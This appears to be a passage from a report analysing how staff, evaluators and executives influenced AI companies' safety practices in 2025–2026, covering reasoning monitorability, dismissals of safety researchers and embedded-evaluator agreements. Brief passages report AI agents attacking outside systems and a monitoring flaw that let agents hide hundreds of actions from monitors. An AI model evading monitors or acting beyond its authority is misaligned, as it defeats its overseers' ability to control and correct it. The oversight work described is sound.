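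Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI reported the change, which was the easy part of the advice to follow. It also released the model, which the paper permitted because it only asked developers to consider monitorability alongside other evidence. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, went further, arguing that companies must not make models more capable by making them harder to scrutinise.

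Balesni, who had since joined OpenAI, wanted a firmer rule too. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, and he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

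OpenAI's research leaders later agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, but this was only a statement. Giving up a design that makes models more capable would be a far greater sacrifice for a company than publishing a test result, especially if its rivals kept using the design. In the leverage formula, the paper scores well on effort and on the number of developers it could reach, but perhaps badly on duration, because fourteen months after its publication the method was already working less well on OpenAI's leading model.

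### Ten people with a small budget

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research considers what safety staff could do at a company that is in a great hurry and says it cares about the dangers of AI but doesn't take them seriously. He imagines that ten of its employees care about the risk that AI systems will act against their developers' intentions. He sometimes imagines that these employees have 3% of the company's computing power.

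These ten people have little political capital, so their safeguards must use few resources and require almost no work from colleagues. The company will drop any safeguard that makes other people's work harder. The ten will keep their jobs as long as the company finds it easier to let them work than to dismiss them. Shlegeris concludes that ten such people are much better than none and could substantially reduce the risk.

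Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about how much of the company's computing power the ten people would get. If the company had 1,000 researchers, an equal share for ten would be 1%. One commenter had persuaded Shlegeris to use a higher figure, because some safety work also helps the company. Another, drawing on experience at Google, guessed 0.3%, because the company would value the team's work less than other research. That commenter also thought almost every useful safeguard would disrupt other people's work, though checking the company's internal use of its models after the fact might be manageable.

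The difference between these budgets is large in practice. At OpenAI's rate, with monitoring taking about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers, the team could monitor the following share of the company's activity:

| Team's share of computing power | Activity it could monitor |
|---|---|
| 3% | 15% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 1.5% |

With the smallest budget, the ten would need a much cheaper kind of monitoring or a very good idea of where the danger was.

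OpenAI's history suggests that even 3% is optimistic. In 2023 it publicly promised 20% of the computing power it then had to the team studying how to control superhuman AI. According to half a dozen sources who spoke to Fortune (2024), the company never kept the promise, and its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. That team had a public commitment and the company's chief scientist as one of its leaders, so ten people with neither would have less bargaining power.

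Some evidence supports Shlegeris's view. OpenAI began monitoring its internal coding work before the Hugging Face attack, so a company can adopt this kind of safeguard before a serious accident forces it to. But OpenAI had many more safety staff than the company in the scenario.

Even safeguards that require few resources may fail for other reasons. Commenters suggested that the company might keep the ten away from information held by other teams, or move its most important work to a small trusted group. It might also come to see people with such worries as troublemakers and stop hiring them.

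### Do safety staff help the company more than they restrain it?

Critics object that safety researchers make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit staff and reassure regulators. Some researchers who worry about AI also end up building it. Several of Anthropic's founders, for example, had helped scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI.

Jacob Coxon's career supports the objection. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's reputation for safety therefore helped it hire someone to make its models more capable.

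The usual reply is that the company would carry on without its safety staff and take fewer precautions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) remained. OpenAI kept launching models, so it evidently didn't need the respectability the departed staff gave it, though this doesn't show that they would have made it safer by staying.

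The argument for staying is most convincing for someone who builds safeguards at a company where few others do. One participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's scenario usually advises staff at such companies to stay, but doesn't apply the argument to Anthropic, where many others would do the same work. The argument is less convincing for a pretraining researcher, whose main effect is to speed up development.

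It also considers one employee at a time. Each of 30 safety researchers may correctly judge that their presence adds little to the company's reputation, even though the 30 together add a lot. If they all stay for that reason, the company keeps its reputation and can still ignore them.

### The exposure of OpenAI's exit agreements

Lawfare argued in 2024 that a safety researcher's resignation should serve as a warning, because the researcher gives up perhaps the best opportunity to work on the problem. The warning is more useful if the researcher can explain why they resigned, but OpenAI's exit agreements stopped many from doing so.

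Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to reveal that this ban existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April.

The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May. The next day Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. On 22 May Vox published the documents, some of them signed by senior executives. On 23 May OpenAI released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would remove the terms from its standard exit paperwork.

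This is unusually good evidence that an intervention worked. Within a week, OpenAI abandoned the exact terms that Vox had exposed, and it had no other known reason to do so then. The documents probably mattered because they made it difficult for executives to present the terms as an oversight. Kokotajlo's success also depended on people willing to pass on documents and a journalist to publish them.

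The change counts as conduct, because OpenAI released former staff from promises it might have enforced. But it directly affected only what former staff could say, and any effect on the testing or security of models had to come later, through other people. Two efforts by others followed that summer. In June, current and former employees of frontier developers published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter reproduced by VentureBeat. Then, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators cited Vox's documents and asked OpenAI about its rules against retaliation and its channels for whistleblowers.

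### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or companies slowed down together.

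In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates at length, Coxon suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also urged researchers at other companies to use the moment to demand different conditions. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

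Amodei's essay came out four days after the resignation, and Altman agreed with it within hours. Coxon may have affected the timing, but the executives were also reacting to a summer of accidents, and METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack two weeks earlier. Coxon described that report as "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". It could have prompted both his resignation and the executives' statements, which might then have come even if he had stayed.

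Some of that month's activity had begun before he left. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test models, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in July.

Coxon accepted that his departure would not slow the race. At the start of December, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios story, noted that Amodei's September essay had produced no new laws. Anthropic had, however, delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, a change in conduct that is closer to what Coxon wanted than any essay. But nothing public ties the delay to Coxon in particular. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. Internal messages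 about the delay, or a draft of Amodei's essay from before 8 September, would help to separate Coxon's influence from theirs.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Korbak and Jasmine Wang, another co-author of the 2025 paper, had also joined OpenAI. Korbak was its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Jasmine Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni on 1 October 2026.

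*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times, describes the dismissals. OpenAI began investigating a leak after The Information's article about Astra, and it suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt. Some of the researchers had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Security staff called the three and some others into meetings and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

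Both sides have since given their accounts in interviews and public statements, reported by The Indian Express (2026) and in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and the "significant breach of trust" went beyond what their letter describes |
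| Contact with outsiders | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt | Many staff work productively with outside safety groups, but these three mishandled information outside company procedures |
| Disappearing messages | A basic security practice in Silicon Valley | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
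| An executive's email | Jasmine Wang had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They added that they had supported the researchers' work and valued their willingness to challenge ideas.

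The public doesn't know what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled, or what the further breach of trust was. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no more specific reason when it defended the dismissals. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep the details private, but he thinks OpenAI's record justifies scepticism. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he disputed. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner said he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about security. That is Aschenbrenner's account, and it doesn't show why OpenAI acted in 2026.

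A comparison with the other employees whom OpenAI questioned would help to judge between the two accounts. The researchers' account would be more likely if some of those employees had communicated with outsiders in the same way, never criticised the company and kept their jobs. OpenAI's would be more likely if it had dismissed others for similar conduct even though they had no history of safety advocacy.

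Whatever the reason, the three lost their jobs, and Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. SB 53 may do little to reassure them, since its protections don't cover messages to an outside researcher.

In a letter of 8 October, the three asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to embed outside assessors. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations, though as Mowshowitz points out, it would have said so in any case. It signed agreements with four assessors in November, but the letter probably didn't cause this, because OpenAI was already finalising contracts when it replied.

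Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, under those agreements, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. But if staff are as frightened as Korbak believes, they may never tell the assessors what they know.

### Why some demands succeeded

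The demands that worked were precise and came with documents or published experiments, and the employer could grant them quickly on its own.

| Demand | Evidence behind it | Who had to agree | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the non-disparagement terms | The agreements themselves | OpenAI | OpenAI dropped them within a week |
| Test and report how well people can monitor models' reasoning | Published experiments | Each developer separately | OpenAI published tests and unfavourable results |
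| Avoid designs that hide reasoning | Published experiments and Astra's results | Several competing developers | OpenAI agreed in principle |
| Slow down AI development | Coxon's experience at two companies | Developers and governments | Executives agreed in principle, and Anthropic delayed one model for reasons that may not involve him |

Four cases can't establish a rule, especially as failed demands are less likely to become known. The same problem affects Wiblin's claim, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, that objections, resignations and disclosures have achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He argues that they work because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and executives fear losing staff who decide they work for the bad guys. That fits how quickly OpenAI dropped its exit terms, but it fits the dismissals less well, because OpenAI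 must have expected them to upset some of the same staff.

A demand that a company can grant in a week is likely to require little sacrifice, so granting it may change little. In the leverage formula, a precise demand's higher probability of success is often offset by the smaller size of its effect. A researcher could get around this by looking for the part of a larger demand that a single company could grant alone. In an example from the 2025 paper, a developer whose model becomes harder to monitor during training could go back to an earlier version. That would sacrifice some capability, but it wouldn't require a law or a rival's consent.

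## When several levels act at once, which one made the difference?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and study unreleased models. Their chief executives had promised this, but employees, evaluators and officials had also been pressing both companies to be more careful, and both had recently lost control of AI agents, so anyone who pushed for the change can claim some credit.

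### From a promise to signed agreements

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment, and an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio quotes him as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems.

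Neither pledge settled the terms. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, all signing in a personal capacity. They wanted at least the following:

1. Evaluators are independent. The developer doesn't own them, has no other significant business with them and doesn't tie their pay to what they find.
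2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the board. The developer can redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and customers' data.
4. The developer can't retaliate against an unflattering report, and evaluators' funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

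GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later, recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI set out its own principles on 22 September, including time for the company to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. These ties conflict with the letter's first condition.

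Talks with nonprofit evaluators took longer. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about any limits. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

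OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge.

### What the companies delivered

The table compares three of the agreements. Anthropic's terms come from its announcement, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes at length. OpenAI's terms come from the evaluators' own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds some details about Apollo.

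| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to undermine human control of themselves or their successors | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| What the developer can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything beyond an agreed set of models, tests and records |
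| Conversations with staff | Much as a colleague would have | With people OpenAI has approved | With people OpenAI has approved |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
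| Payment from the developer | Not reported | Not reported | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |

Anthropic came much closer to giving METR employee-level access. Its staff can talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But the ban on sharing architecture details could matter. OpenAI's Astra became harder to monitor after changes that a senator's letter attributed to its design, and an evaluator who can't see Claude's design would find it harder to explain a similar change there.

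METR is also the only evaluator with this access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs the company's approval before it publishes. Anthropic compared the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the state and banks can't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. METR does have a reputation to protect, though, and Anthropic was already discussing pilots in which nonprofits would fund themselves.

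OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. According to NPR, if an employee without OpenAI's approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious limit. Transluce will study at least one such model and send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which has power over OpenAI. But the public will see results only for models that OpenAI has already released, and many of the dangers that embedded evaluators are best able to find arise before release.

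METR's work at OpenAI can be compared directly with its work at Anthropic, because the evaluator and its methods are the same. OpenAI gave METR one training run to assess for misaligned behaviour, the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) METR's skill and reputation can't explain why it got less at OpenAI than at Anthropic, so the difference probably comes from the companies.

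Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

OpenAI did better on the letter's second condition because it admitted four organisations at once. Its terms had also improved since the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Both worked under escort and wrote a 61-page report for the company, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers when redactions have weakened their conclusions.

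That summer exercise is also the best evidence that embedded evaluators can change safety practice. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

### Checking five explanations

The companies may have admitted evaluators because of accidents, staff pressure, executives' convictions, the prospect of regulation, or the evaluators' own preparation. Each cause should have left different evidence, some of it in the differences between companies.

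| Company | Known break-ins by its agents | Leader publicly backed embedding | Took part in METR's pilot of early 2026 | Signed the White House Accord | Embedded evaluators by mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with less access |
| Google | None known | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Meta | None known | Not among those the letter cites | Yes | Yes | None known |
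| xAI | None known | Yes | No | Yes | None known |

If accidents drove the change, the companies whose agents had caused harm should have opened up afterwards and the others should not have. The table supports this only weakly, because there are ten ways to pick two companies from five, so a factor present at exactly two companies would match the outcome by chance one time in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI also had other things in common. For example, in September both were planning to go public within a year. This gave them a reason to reassure investors, which Google and Meta did not have because they were already listed.

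The companies also didn't respond in order of the size of their accidents. OpenAI's agents carried out the best-known attack, yet Anthropic promised first, delivered first and gave more. Some outside scrutiny also came before the accidents. METR published reviews of two Anthropic risk reports, one in October 2025 and the other in March 2026.

OpenAI and the evaluators probably started planning the summer exercise before anyone at OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack, even though the exercise began on the day the company disclosed its role in it. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack had come only two days earlier, and a company would struggle to agree terms, choose researchers and prepare secure devices for them in that time. Dated emails between OpenAI and the evaluators could confirm when the planning started.

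If staff pressure made the difference, employees should have been demanding outside evaluators before 12 September, and the clearest results should have come where staff were best organised. Employees had been asking for caution, but mostly for other things, such as a slower pace or limits on military use. The closest to a demand for outside evaluators was Tomek Korbak's argument inside OpenAI that METR needed more access to investigate the attack. Google's staff had also organised, with no comparable result. Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay, early enough to affect its timing, but a commitment to give outsiders such deep access probably took longer to work out.

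An executive who believed in outside scrutiny would offer it early and give more than others could force from the company. Anthropic fits this description best, since it had let METR review its work before the accidents and made its pledge alone, though its attempt to control publication fits less well. Altman's pledge could have come from conviction or from a wish not to look worse than a rival. OpenAI's narrower terms suggest that any conviction had limits, but they could also have come from a fear of leaks. Both companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors, and OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak that September.

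A leader's public support was not enough on its own. The evaluators' letter cites posts by Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind alongside Amodei's and Altman's, but neither xAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have announced a similar arrangement that autumn.

The prospect of regulation should have affected companies facing the same rules in similar ways, especially near a deadline. All five companies signed the Accord on 29 September, 17 days after the pledges, so signing it can't have caused the pledges. It may have helped turn OpenAI's pledge into agreements, since OpenAI cited its Accord commitments when it announced those agreements. Signatories have until the end of December to hire an auditor, so Google, Meta and xAI could still follow, and a comparison in mid-November is early.

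California's lawsuit came too late to explain OpenAI's agreements. Bonta sued on the day OpenAI announced them, and Transluce's own announcement was dated three days earlier. His subpoena of 30 September might have mattered more. Companies might also have offered outside evaluation to discourage stricter rules, and NDTV reports that they were presenting it as a way to advance safely without slowing down. Testing this explanation would require messages in which executives discussed the pledge as an alternative to a law.

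Preparation by evaluators passes its hoop test. If it mattered, the companies should have chosen evaluators they already knew, and mostly they did. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had run a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. A METR employee had also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Apollo had already tested OpenAI's training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

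The evaluators had also worked on terms for outside evaluations. METR's spring report was an early use of AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for these evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum publishes. A developer that wanted to act quickly could therefore start from a draft standard. But Google and Meta had taken part in the same pilot, so having prepared evaluators wasn't enough either.

### Necessary causes, accelerants and causes that can't be separated

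The executives had to consent, because no law required either company to admit anyone, but they could have consented out of fear or calculation rather than conviction. Altman probably would not have made his pledge, at least that month, without Amodei's, because he made it in response and promised the same thing. A rival's example can evidently influence a developer within hours, though in this case the agreements took two months and were weaker than the example.

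The nonprofits' preparation was probably necessary for evaluators like them to gain access. METR's team had access 33 days after Amodei's essay, and an organisation with no record of protecting secrets would have struggled to pass a security review so quickly. Without METR or Apollo, though, a developer could still have hired a consultancy, as Anthropic did with Accenture, and called it an embedded evaluator. The nonprofits' work therefore better explains who gained access and what they may publish than why the companies made a promise at all.

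The Accord and the evaluators' letter came after the pledges, so they could only have hastened the agreements or improved their terms. The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of METR's bargaining, because a METR employee signed the letter and METR asked for similar conditions in its own name. Anthropic softened its position on publication around the time of both the letter and the bargaining.

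Accidents, staff pressure and executives' convictions are harder still to separate. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for instance, may have influenced Amodei directly or through his staff. A June draft of his essay that already proposed embedded evaluators would show that neither the July attack nor Coxon was necessary for the proposal. If the idea first appeared in a draft after the attack, that would support the accident explanation but not rule out staff pressure or conviction.

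### Why shares of credit don't add up to 100%

Even with complete evidence about these causes, we couldn't assign each a fixed share of the credit. Suppose that whether a developer admits evaluators depends only on whether it has had a serious accident and whether capable evaluators are ready to start. The table gives made-up probabilities that the developer admits evaluators within a year.

| | Evaluators not ready | Evaluators ready |
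|---|---|---|
| No accident | 5% | 20% |
| Accident | 10% | 80% |

With both the accident and prepared evaluators, the chance is 80%, which is 75 percentage points higher than with neither. Without the accident, it would have been 20%, so the accident made a difference of 60 points, or 80% of the 75-point increase. Without prepared evaluators, it would have been 10%, so they made a difference of 70 points, or 93% of the increase. The two shares add up to 173%.

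Both calculations are correct, but they count the same 55 points, which occur only when the accident and the preparation happen together. In the extreme case, where a change requires both, each is responsible for 100% of it and the shares add up to 200%.

The shares can also add up to zero. If Anthropic's example and the Accord were each enough to make OpenAI sign its agreements, OpenAI would still have signed with either one removed. Each would then get 0% of the credit, even though OpenAI would not have signed without at least one of them.

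The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit among causes so that their shares add up to 100%. It averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. In the example, the accident adds 5 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, an average of 32.5. Prepared evaluators add 15 if they come first and 70 if they come second, an average of 42.5. The accident therefore gets 43% of the credit and the evaluators get 57%. This is a reasonable way to divide a prize, but it doesn't measure how much would have changed without the accident, which is still 60 points.

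Someone deciding where to put effort needs a different figure, the difference they can expect to make given what others are likely to do. In early 2026 an evaluator couldn't have known whether an accident was coming. If the chance was 30%, preparing would have raised the chance of admission by

0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 15 = 31.5 percentage points

That figure can go into the leverage formula as the increase in the probability of success. It depends heavily on the chance of an accident, which the evaluator doesn't control. The figure would be 15 if an accident were impossible and 70 if one were certain. Even if two groups each make an honest estimate of this kind, a funder who adds the estimates together may pay twice for the same change.
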